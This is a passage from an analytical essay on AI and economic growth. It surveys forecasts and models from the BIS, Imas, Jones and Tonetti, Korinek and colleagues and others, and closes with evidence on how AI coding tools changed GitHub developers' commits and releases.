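More broadly, Coyle complains that economists ask how much AI will raise productivity but rarely ask what the productivity will be for. One of her examples is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Jones and colleagues. This is the Anthropic model that Moll and Imas cite, and it traces how AI might take over cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 2.4 per cent a year in its modest scenario and 15.4 per cent in its extreme one, where unemployment also rises to 12 per cent.

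Coyle argues that a technology creates economic value only by meeting people's needs, and that once somebody has solved a problem, further growth has to come from unsolved problems whose solutions people value. In the mid-19th century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of comfortable reading light. By the late 20th century, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity generation is now only about 2 per cent of British GDP, and printing 0.5 per cent, though the economy couldn't do without either. She expects AI's share of GDP to shrink in the same way.

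She is probably right about where AI's share will end up, but we can infer little from that about growth on the way there. Electricity's share is small today, yet electricity helped bring about a surge in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. People also have plenty of unsolved problems, including dementia and expensive housing. Her argument is strongest where AI makes more of what people already have enough of, such as marketing emails.

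### Nordhaus's tests and AI companies' sales

Nordhaus looked for signs that the economy was close to a "singularity", a point after which progress in computing and AI makes growth accelerate sharply. His demand-side test, as Gulf News explains in *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, was whether digital products such as games, films and computers would eventually absorb most spending. Falling prices can lead to that only if demand is elastic.

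Other tests concern production. As a singularity approaches, productivity growth should speed up and capital's share of income should approach 100 per cent, but productivity growth had been slowing. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, concluded that the singularity was not near. A forum summary of his six tests interprets this as not before 2100. The share of business income going to computers has fallen since 2000, which is consistent with his conclusion.

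But these tests could easily miss a sudden change. Nordhaus published the final version in 2021, before ChatGPT, and a fast-growing product accounts for little of the economy for most of its rise. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026. In September, Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* gave a similar figure for OpenAI. Both figures come from unnamed sources, and together they equal about 0.1 per cent of world output. Nine more doublings would take these sales past half of today's world output, but growth could equally stop after five, at around the share that computers reached.

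AI sales show that many customers will pay today's prices. But most of those customers are presumably businesses, which may buy AI to make the same amount more cheaply, so their spending doesn't prove that anyone wants extra output.

Some of the industry's revenue is also weak evidence of demand for AI. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes "circular financing" in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that then spends the money on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales before any outside customer has paid for anything.

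The largest cloud companies' capital spending has outpaced their earnings, so some are borrowing. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, think the boom can last only if AI companies' earnings meet high expectations. BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul calls the potential demand for AI services "clearly vast" in a study that The Business Times reported in *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust*. He adds that the more capacity the industry builds, the larger the productivity gains it needs to justify the expense.

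### A shrinking share for consumers

Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) has also modelled what might happen over several decades if investment keeps taking a larger share of output. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a BIS working paper from October, warns that automation could deprive AI innovators of the consumer market that rewards them. The BIS described an earlier draft of the model in its June report.

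The model divides production into tasks, and AI can take over a growing share of them. Households are either workers or owners of capital, and workers spend more of each extra dollar than owners do. Firms invest in a new product or in automating another task only if they expect to recover the cost. The slowdown develops in four steps.

1. AI takes over tasks, and income moves from workers to owners.
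2. Owners put much of this income into more AI, so investment's share of output rises and consumption's share falls.
3. Firms foresee a smaller market for what their next innovation would produce, and the expected return falls.
4. When the return no longer covers the cost, firms stop innovating and automating, and productivity stalls even though the technology could go further.

Suppose the economy produces 100 units, of which consumers buy 80. An innovator expects lifetime profits equal to 2 per cent of a year's consumer spending, or 1.6 units, and the innovation costs 1.2 units, so the innovator develops it. Output later doubles to 200, but investment takes 60 per cent of it, so consumers still buy 80. The expected profit from the next innovation is still 1.6 units. If its cost has doubled with the economy, to 2.4 units, nobody will develop it.

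Rungcharoenkitkul set productivity growth, profit margins and the life of products at standard values. He created four scenarios by varying how much work AI can take over and how much innovation relies on consumers. The natural rate in the table is the interest rate at which total spending matches what the economy can produce without pushing inflation up or down.

| Scenario | Output growth | Workers' share of income | Natural rate |
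|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Falls less than under the bottleneck, if at all | Stays at its old level |
| Limited productivity boost | Moves to a higher steady rate | Falls less than under the bottleneck, if at all | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below 2% | Falls, but less than with transformative AI | Rises, then drops below its old level |

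These are simulations, and the BIS doesn't say which is most likely. The result depends on how much AI profits rely on consumers, how quickly competition reduces margins, and how soon AI products become obsolete, all of which are uncertain.

The fall in consumers' share of output need not shrink the market either. If output grew by 30 per cent a year for ten years while consumers' share halved, consumer spending would still rise almost sevenfold. The bottleneck would then appear only if the cost of each innovation rose faster than that spending. This is possible because ideas get harder to find, but AI also makes research cheaper. Firms that sell to other firms could also earn a return from investment spending, at least while the expansion lasts.

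The June account of the model focuses on interest rates and inflation and proposes no specific remedy for the bottleneck. Elsewhere in the same report, the BIS recommends competition policy to spread the gains from AI more widely. In this model, such a policy could lower prices and leave consumers with more to spend, but it could also reduce the reward for innovation by thinning profit margins.

### When machines stand idle

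A more immediate danger is that spending falls so far that firms leave existing machines unused. Imas illustrates this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner is full after 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over both fishing and harvesting, the workers have no income, and the owners want only 200 items a day from machines that could supply 10,000.

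He then puts numbers on the idea. Part of consumption, the baseline, doesn't depend on income, and people spend a fraction of every dollar they receive on top of that. Without investment,

GDP = baseline consumption / (1 − average fraction of income spent)

At the start, workers receive 60 per cent of income and spend 90 cents of each dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. Average spending is 62 cents per dollar, so baseline spending of 38 gives a GDP of 100. AI then cuts workers' share to 5 per cent and lowers prices by 30 per cent. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Average spending falls to 23.5 cents per dollar, and GDP drops to 52.

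Imas thinks GDP is unlikely to fall, partly because workers' share would have to collapse first. But in this example, with the baseline at 40, a modest drop is enough, since GDP shrinks once workers' share falls below 57 per cent. His other reasons are stronger. People keep inventing new things to want, from air conditioning to video games, and governments would probably act before the economy shrank.

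The fear that the extra output will lack buyers also partly conflicts with the argument that human services could slow growth. If people insist on human carers and musicians, those services may slow growth, but the carers and musicians earn wages and spend them. If people accept machines instead, workers lose that income, but human services no longer hold growth back. Scarce land, however, could slow growth without giving workers any income.

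### Whether investment can fill the gap

Imas's first calculation leaves out investment, which is also a source of demand. An owner who orders a factory instead of a yacht still pays builders and machine makers. Such spending on AI already raises economic activity and can add to inflation in the near term, CNA reports in *BIS says AI boom risks clouding central banks' inflation signals*.

When Imas adds investment to his example, it starts at 15 per cent of output. After the fall in wages, it would have to exceed 50 per cent to keep GDP at 100, which he calls unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. Whether they do depends on growth itself, because capital has to expand along with output:

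Investment's share of output = (capital ÷ output) × (growth rate + rate at which capital wears out)

He assumes capital worth three years of output. If 3 per cent of that capital wears out each year, investing 15 per cent of output supports growth of 2 per cent a year, and investing 50 per cent supports about 14 per cent. An economy growing at Amodei's rates would therefore need roughly the savings rate that worries Imas.

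This reply fails if AI can replace workers sooner than the economy can build. Suppose AI takes over most office work in three years, but shortages of lithography machines and turbines, along with slow permits, limit new factories for ten years. Owners would have large savings and too few projects to invest in, so the supply shortages could leave demand too low. The reply also fails if investors doubt that anyone will buy the final products. In Imas's example, output then settles at about 37.

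Central banks could respond by cutting interest rates, which encourages people to borrow and invest. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that such cuts can turn an AI slump into an AI boom, although AI also worsens the short-run trade-off between inflation and employment. But rates can't fall far below zero, because savers would hold cash instead. Cheap loans also don't help a firm that expects no customers.

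Lower prices similarly help by letting people buy more with the money they have. They do little for someone who has lost all income, or for an owner who already has everything he wants. People who expect prices to keep falling may also put off purchases, and debts become harder to repay as wages and sales shrink.

### Who would have to spend, and how much

Owners could close the gap by spending more of their profits. Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, derive how much of the savings from automation they must spend to replace the purchases of the workers who lost their jobs:

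Fraction that owners must spend = λ(1 − η)w / (w − c)

Here w is the wage for a task, c is what AI costs to do it, η is the fraction of lost income that displaced workers recover elsewhere, and λ is the fraction of income they spend. AI hurts demand most when it is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces. Suppose the wage is $50, AI costs $20, workers recover 40 per cent of their lost income, and they spend 80 per cent of their income. Workers then spend $24 less and owners save $30, so owners must spend 80 per cent of the saving to replace the lost spending. If AI costs almost nothing, they need to spend only 48 per cent. If it costs $40, they save only $10, which can't replace $24 of spending even if they spend all of it.

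A single firm also has little reason to consider the sales lost when it replaces a worker, because it keeps the whole saving while most of the lost sales fall on other firms. Falk and Tsoukalas show that spending by owners reduces this problem but can't remove it.

Governments can buy the output, as the United States did with the Liberty ships, or move income to people who will spend it. How much they can do depends on taxes, debt and politics. In Imas's example, if nothing else filled the gap, workers would need 57 per cent of income to keep GDP at 100. They would earn only 5 per cent, so transfers would have to reach 52 per cent of GDP, well above what American governments now spend in total. Rapid investment would make the necessary transfers much smaller.

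Imas favours a sovereign wealth fund, which would give everybody a share of the income from capital. Alaska has one, which in recent years has usually paid each resident about $1,000 to $2,000 annually. If capital earned 95 per cent of GDP, a fund would have to own more than half of the country's capital to pay out 52 per cent of GDP.

The fund would also have to own more than shares in AI companies, or it could miss most of the income it was meant to distribute. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), physical capital becomes the new bottleneck once AI replaces human cognitive work, and the share of income that goes to AI services falls towards zero. Countries that rent their AI from abroad would have an additional problem, since they could not tax or buy many of the machines that replaced their workers.

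## What happens when automation reaches every task

The strongest argument for explosive growth is based on the fact that a country can turn this year's output into more machines next year, but not into more adult workers. If machines could do every task, the number of people would no longer limit production, and a country could expand its workforce by reinvesting its output.

### Growth from reinvestment alone

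In an economy that depends on human workers, investment can't sustain growth by itself. Suppose a country invests 20 per cent of its output, and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year. With a fixed workforce and no new ideas, each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output than the one before. Once capital is worth four years of output, all the investment goes to replacing what wears out, and growth stops.

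If machines also do the work, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Output per unit of capital no longer falls as capital accumulates, so output keeps growing as fast as capital does:

Growth = (saving rate × output per unit of capital) − depreciation rate

| Output per unit of capital | Growth if the country saves 20% | Growth if it saves 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 2/3 | 8.3% | 21.7% |
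| 1 | 15% | 35% |

Jones and Tonetti take American capital to be worth 2.5 years of output, and Korinek and colleagues take it to be worth 3.5, so today's economy is close to the top row. Automation could even lower output per unit of capital at first, because the robots that replace workers add to the capital stock. If wages are 60 per cent of output and robots cost one year of the wages they replace, capital rises from 3 to 3.6 years of output. Growth at a 20 per cent saving rate is then only 0.6 per cent.

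But owners would now receive all the income and earn about 23 per cent a year on their capital, so they would probably save much more. If they saved half of output, growth would be about 9 per cent. Reinvestment would therefore produce double-digit growth only if machines were very cheap and productive or owners reinvested most of what they earned, as in Binder's calculation for factories.

### Why growth could accelerate

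New ideas raise output per unit of capital, so the same saving rate produces more growth. Suppose a country saves 20 per cent of its output and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year. Output per unit of capital starts at two thirds, and better designs raise it by 3 per cent a year. Output initially grows by 11.3 per cent a year, with 8.3 points from reinvestment and 3 from ideas. Growth reaches 15.9 per cent after ten years and 22.1 per cent after twenty, even though ideas arrive at a steady rate.

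New ideas would probably arrive faster and faster, because a growing economy could also build more machine researchers. Total factor productivity (TFP) has historically grown about a third as fast as research effort. If effort grows by 11.3 per cent a year along with the economy, TFP can grow by nearly 4 per cent. That speeds up the economy, which can then fund still more research. This loop can continue even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the historical rate. In the equations, output becomes infinite within a finite time, though a shortage of land or energy would slow growth before then.

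Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that an AI workforce would restore an old link between output and population. For most of history, more output supported more people, some of whom had useful ideas, and growth gradually sped up. The link broke when richer families began to have fewer children. With AI, output could again produce more workers and researchers. They add that an AI workforce could expand very quickly, and that automating many tasks within a few years would concentrate a large gain in output in that period.

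They review nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend, and argue that none decisively rules out explosive growth. Several weak obstacles could still make it unlikely in combination. If each of nine independent obstacles had a 10 per cent chance of preventing an explosion, the chance of getting past all of them would be only 39 per cent. The obstacles are unlikely to be independent, though, since a government determined to grow its economy quickly might remove several at once.

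In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy published in Asterisk, Besiroglu also appeals to history. He argues that growth sped up greatly after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and that poor countries have often grown by more than 10 per cent a year while catching up with rich ones. The early accelerations are weak precedents, because they multiplied a growth rate that was close to zero and so added only a few percentage points. Catch-up growth is better evidence, but only of how fast an economy can build. China built factories, ports and cities fast enough to grow by about 10 per cent a year for three decades, but it could copy technology from other countries.

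### Progress that spreads between fields

In the loop between output and research, all technology counts as one stock of ideas. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2025) divide technology into fields in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* They model an innovation network, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and ask when this effect outweighs the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

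Links between fields can make progress accelerate even when each field alone would slow down. Suppose a doubling of efficiency in software leads, through better tools and cheaper research, to 0.7 of a further doubling in software, and that hardware works the same way. Progress in either field alone would slow, because one doubling leads to 0.7 of a doubling, then 0.49, then 0.34. Now suppose a doubling in either field also leads to 0.4 of a doubling in the other. If both fields double, each gains 1.1 further doublings, 0.7 from its own progress and 0.4 from the other's, so progress accelerates.

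Bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion in such a network. A shortage of chips weakens the software loop, but if better software also speeds up chip design, the shortage eases as the loop runs. The explosion fails only if bottlenecks push the combined effect below one. This could easily happen where a link depends on slow physical work, such as equipping a chip factory. The size of most of these links is very uncertain.

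### How much difference the last tasks make

Under the weak-link formula, long-run growth differs sharply between automating 95 per cent of tasks and automating all of them. Jones and Tonetti point out that if people must always do the last 5 per cent, output rises a great deal and then grows only as fast as people get better at those tasks (assumed to be 0.5 per cent a year). If machines take over the last 5 per cent as well, growth explodes.

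That contrast concerns the very long run, and partial automation could still cause a burst of fast growth before then. Suppose machines take over half of all work at almost no cost, the people who did it move to the other half, and capital expands to match. The next table shows the gain in output, calculated with the formula Tadepalli applied to research tasks, and the extra annual growth if the change takes 5 or 15 years.

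| σ | Total gain in output | Extra growth per year over 5 years | Extra growth per year over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 22% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 32% | 10% |
| 0.61 | 5.9 times | 43% | 13% |

The speed of automation matters about as much here as σ does. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion with GATE, a model in which investment in computing power leads to automation and the extra output pays for more computing power. According to *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in the model passes 30 per cent a year once AI does about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks, which surprised the model's developers. Their default σ is 0.61, and growth usually still accelerated massively when they made the bottlenecks much tighter.

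They also call the model's early growth "far too aggressive to be plausible". GATE therefore provides better evidence that explosive growth doesn't require complete automation than it does about when such growth might happen. The burst of growth would also fade once machines had taken over half the work, unless they went on to take over more.

### Two simulations by Jones and Tonetti

Jones and Tonetti have simulated a feedback loop in which a share of output pays for research, the research improves the machines, and the better machines take over more tasks. They set σ at 0.3, investment at 20 per cent of output and depreciation at 5 per cent, and assume that ideas get harder to find at the historical rate.

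In one simulation, machines improve as they have in American private business, where their lead over people has grown by 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. For about 75 years, the results look the same whether machines will eventually do every task or leave 3 per cent to people for ever.

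In the other simulation, machines in every sector improve as they have in the computer sector, with a lead that grows by 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, well above what the United States has averaged since. If the whole economy began to behave like the computer sector only now, these milestones would come at least six years later.

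The slow simulation is less secure than its gentle path suggests. Jones and Tonetti summarise all the feedback from output to ideas to automation in one number, Φ. When Φ is below one, the growth rate of income per person eventually settles at

Long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

They estimate a Φ of 0.95 for private business. With population growing by 1 per cent a year, that implies long-run growth of 19 per cent, although the economy would take a very long time to reach it. A Φ of 0.8 would give 4 per cent, and a Φ above one would give explosive growth. The estimate for the computer sector is 2.06. When Φ is this close to one, no one can measure it accurately enough to tell which of these outcomes to expect, but growth approaches its long-run rate so slowly that the error matters little for the next few decades.

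The results also differ between versions of the paper. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti put the gain in output by 2060 at 19 per cent, and in March they cut it to 13 per cent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that the fastest case in a later version reaches 13 per cent growth by 2040, even though that version uses a lower σ. Bayesian Investor, who assumes capable robots by about 2030, forecasts at least 30 per cent.

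Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. Their main lesson is that a long tail of human tasks delays an explosion. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) shows that such a tail need not prevent one. In its model, AI learns each task from data produced by doing that task, so it learns tasks with little data more slowly. If the stock of capital is fixed, the share of tasks left to people shrinks more and more slowly. It might take 10 years to halve, then 20, then 40. But if people can also accumulate capital, growth still explodes at a finite date, even when tasks are strong complements. The proof doesn't determine that date, which could be 20 or 200 years away. Wages stagnate in the long run.

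### Work that growth can do without

In these models, every task is essential. Pascual Restrepo questions this in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bara (2025) restates the definition in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*: work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of a little more of it. All other work is supplementary. Energy production is surely a bottleneck, while professional sport is probably supplementary, since we can build more factories without holding more football matches.

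In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages approach the cost of the computing power that could replace a worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Growth can continue indefinitely even if machines never do the last 5 per cent of tasks, provided that none of those tasks is a bottleneck.

Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people may keep doing for several decades, such as caring for a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Only the wiring, and perhaps the deal, seems necessary for industry to expand. But GDP counts what people buy as well as what industry needs. If families spent a growing share of their income on human carers and teachers, measured GDP growth would slow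 even while the number of factories was still growing explosively.

Bara considers an example in which physical work is harder to automate because it takes ten million times as much computing as cognitive work. If computing power grows by 22 per cent a year, AI takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. In between, workers keep half of all income. If computing power instead kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2022, AI would take over physical work after about 15 years.

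Bara gives cognitive and physical work equal weights in his growth formula and sets σ to one. If computing power then grew by 22 per cent a year, the economy would grow by about 10 per cent a year, even if people did all the physical work for ever. With a σ of 0.5, growth would gradually fall towards the rate at which physical work expands. Whether growth requires automating every task therefore depends on σ as well as on which tasks are left.

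### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas accept that growth could explode in theory. They say that a slightly extended version of the growth model they teach undergraduates can produce a short-term explosion, because automation replaces labour with capital and so removes labour as a bottleneck. But they argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years requires five assumptions to hold together:

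1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting to goods that still need human workers or scarce physical inputs.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value.
5. Technology grows explosively because AI automates research and development.

Growth of 10 per cent a year requires fast automation, but the automation need not reach every task. After 15 years, output is 3.1 times as large with growth of 10 per cent as with growth of 2 per cent. Under the assumptions of the last table, machines could produce that difference by taking over 43 per cent of all work if σ is 0.5, or 55 per cent if it is 0.3. Either would still be an enormous change in 15 years, and the calculation assumes that the machines cost almost nothing and that everyone they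 replace finds other work.

Growth also requires buyers and investment, since saving produces no growth if owners can't find projects worth financing. Continued spending on automated goods affects how long fast growth lasts more than whether it begins. Spending shifts gradually, so a burst of growth could raise output several times over before people were spending most of their money on services provided by humans.

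Double-digit economic growth does not seem to require explosive technology growth. Reinvestment alone gives 15 per cent growth if capital produces output equal to its own value each year. Growth also reaches double digits in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, although faster innovation adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity there. Moll and Imas could reply that machines productive enough to replace their own value each year would require a large advance in technology. That is a fair point about robots, but human engineers could make that advance, and it would not have to be repeated every year.

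The assumption about cyber incidents is the weakest of the five. A single attack that destroyed 5 per cent of a year's output would cut growth once, and the economy would then recover. To hold growth down by two percentage points every year, the damage would have to increase by about 2 per cent of GDP each year. Still, Jones warns that weak links may cause the dangers of AI to arrive before the benefits, because damaging one link can do great harm. An AI system that excels only at software could add little to GDP and still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

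So double-digit growth needs fewer conditions than Moll and Imas suggest. Their estimate of 4 to 5 per cent growth is still a reasonable middle one, because fast automation and matching investment are hard to achieve together in 15 years. They describe the uncertainty as enormous and don't call the figure a forecast.

The bet they cite is weaker evidence of their confidence than it might seem. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill of Forethought and two others. Ho put up the larger share of the $240,000, and Imas isn't part of the bet. MacAskill's side wins if output per person grows by at least 15 per cent in any year through 2033, measured from its previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

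At these odds, Moll's side profits on average if the probability of such growth is below 20 per cent. Someone who put it at 15 per cent would be taking explosive growth very seriously, but could still sensibly bet with Moll. MacAskill's side might also want better odds than its beliefs imply, because $40,000 would matter less to people in a much richer world.

### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios for 2030. Their model sets σ at 0.5, covers only cognitive work, which employs 62 per cent of American workers, and leaves out advances in robotics.

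The gain in GDP depends mainly on three numbers multiplied together: the share of tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it for those tasks, and how much it raises productivity each time.

| Scenario | Tasks AI can affect | Use on those tasks | Productivity gain per use | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 35% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 57% | 8.3% higher |
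| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 123% | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4 per cent in the modest one, and annual growth reaches about 15 per cent in 2030. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes this as an economy that doubles every four and a half years, but the model stops in 2030, so it can't show whether such growth would last long enough for even one doubling.

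The extreme result also depends on the supply of capital responding quickly. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors can add more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, because much of it is computing equipment that world markets finance and companies build in a year or two. The State of AI reports that halving the responsiveness of capital supply cuts the GDP gain from 32 to 21.3 per cent and leaves the average wage 9.2 per cent below its path without AI. Delays in getting memory chips, turbines and transformers make this weaker response worth taking seriously.

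Other omissions could make the scenarios too cautious. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the extreme scenario as probably the result of AI systems that improve themselves, but the model doesn't include this self-improvement. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they omit important feedback between research and automation, and that their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is likely a lower bound.

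### Forecasts side by side

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on productivity. He assumes that firms will find it worthwhile to automate about 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years and that costs on those tasks will fall by about 14 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a TFP gain of roughly 0.7 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year.

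Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimated gains from AI of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their estimate allows for Baumol's cost disease, in which industries with slower gains hold back the total. The International Monetary Fund estimated in April 2025 that AI would add about 0.5 points a year to world growth until 2030. Tom Cunningham's compendium, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), includes a forecast of 1.5 points a year for labour productivity. Korinek and colleagues attribute that forecast to Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs.

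Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI-company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected American economic growth of 2.5 per cent by 2030. They also expected substantial advances in AI, so they evidently foresee strong bottlenecks or slow adoption.

Most of the forecasts below 3 per cent a year assume that AI takes over a small share of tasks or does so slowly, so they are poor evidence against the full-automation argument. Figures in the table with a plus sign are additions to growth, and the others are total growth rates.

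| Forecast | Horizon | Growth per year | Automation | Bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | Under +0.1 points (TFP) | About 5% of tasks | Gain limited to the automated tasks' share of costs |
| OECD | 10 years | +0.25 to +0.6 points (TFP) | Gradual adoption | Slow industries hold back the total |
| IMF | 2025–30 | About +0.5 points (world GDP) | Gradual productivity gains | Electricity can raise costs |
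| Aghion and Bunel | 10 years | +0.7 points (TFP) | More than Acemoglu allows | As for Acemoglu |
| Briggs and Kodnani | 10 years after wide adoption | +1.5 points (labour productivity) | Up to a quarter of current work | Few, as displaced workers find other jobs |
| Karger and colleagues' survey | 2030 | 2.5% | Each respondent's own view | Each respondent's own view |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2030 | 2.4% | 4% of tasks | σ = 0.5, no new robots |
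| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 2030 | About 4% | 12% of tasks | σ = 0.5, no new robots |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2030 | About 15% | 30% of tasks | σ = 0.5, no new robots, fast supply of capital |
| Moll and Imas | 10–15 years | 4–5% | Slower than AI's capabilities | Messy jobs, human services, scarce inputs, weak demand |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | 2075 | 2.5% | Continues at the historical pace | σ = 0.3 |
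| Jones and Tonetti, computer sector | 2040 | Nearly 10% | Whole economy automates like computing | σ = 0.3 |
| Bayesian Investor | 2040 | At least 30% | General-purpose robots by about 2030 | Energy, but not human labour |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | No fixed date | About 30% | AI can replace human labour broadly | Real, but not decisive |

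## What has happened to output as AI reasoning improved

Most of the forecasts in the last table are for 2030 or later, but the period since early 2025 allows a rough early test. AI systems became much better at reasoning in that time, while most factories, power grids and laws changed little. If a shortage of reasoning had been the main constraint on the economy, this improvement should have raised output somewhat by now.

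### How much reasoning improved

| Measure | Early in the period | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 142 (o1, December 2024) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, share of problems solved | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR time horizon, 50% success | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) |

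FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. Its scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the index values from Epoch AI, and the time horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* and its May 2026 update.

Each series has a weakness. The index has no natural unit, so a 25-point rise can't be converted into a percentage gain in reasoning. Epoch AI corrected its mathematics problems in June 2026 after finding many errors, so the two scores refer to slightly different sets of problems, though no correction could explain a rise from 5 to almost 98 per cent. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test tasks are too short. A 50 per cent success rate would also be useless to many employers because they would have to find out which half of the work was wrong.

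All three series rely mostly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. They are strong evidence that AI got better at mathematics and programming, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

### From lines of code to software that people use

Any effect on output should appear first in programming, because AI is unusually good at it and public records track each stage of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. When a developer began using an AI tool, the study compared their next few months of activity with the same period a year earlier for a developer who had been similarly active in the starting week. Using the previous year avoids comparisons with people whose own AI use went unrecorded.

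The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task alone. A commit is a saved batch of changes. A pull request is a request for colleagues to review a finished change and add it to the shared program. A release is a version packaged for users.

| Stage of production | Level after adoption, compared with before |
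|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by as much as 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to review the code and decide what to publish. In their model, this implies an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage. Their estimate, which comes from data on AI instead of older machines, is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

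With an elasticity of 0.25, making half of a production process free raises output by only 26 per cent if people keep doing their current tasks. Output would be 2.5 times as high if everyone whose work the machines took over moved to the other half. Releases may therefore have risen only slightly partly because people have changed their tasks so little. But many developers on GitHub choose their own tasks and could easily have moved from writing code to publishing it, so something else probably held releases back too, such as a lack of users waiting for them.

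The drop from 180 to 30 per cent may also overstate how much of the gain disappears, because the figures average each developer's percentage change, and less active developers gained most. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217 per cent in the least active quarter and 62 per cent in the most active. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and another from 20 to 32, their average gain is 130 per cent, but their total commits rise by only 67 per cent.

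The release figure also covers only developers who had published something in the weeks before adoption, fewer than one in five of those who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code. If these were mostly the busier developers, part of the drop comes from comparing different people. A count of releases also doesn't measure what each one contains. If each release now contained twice as many improvements, 30 per cent more releases would mean 160 per cent more improvements.

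Developers also choose when to adopt a tool, perhaps just as a busy project begins. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to two coding tools that don't use AI, and found very small effects. Their estimate for the earliest AI tools also agrees with a field experiment. But they observe each developer for only about 30 weeks after adoption, which is too short for many large programs. Public records also leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves.

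Better reasoning raised coding activity further. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits shrank and then levelled off during 2025, but rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. So writing code had not reached its limit, but the later stages did not grow as fast.

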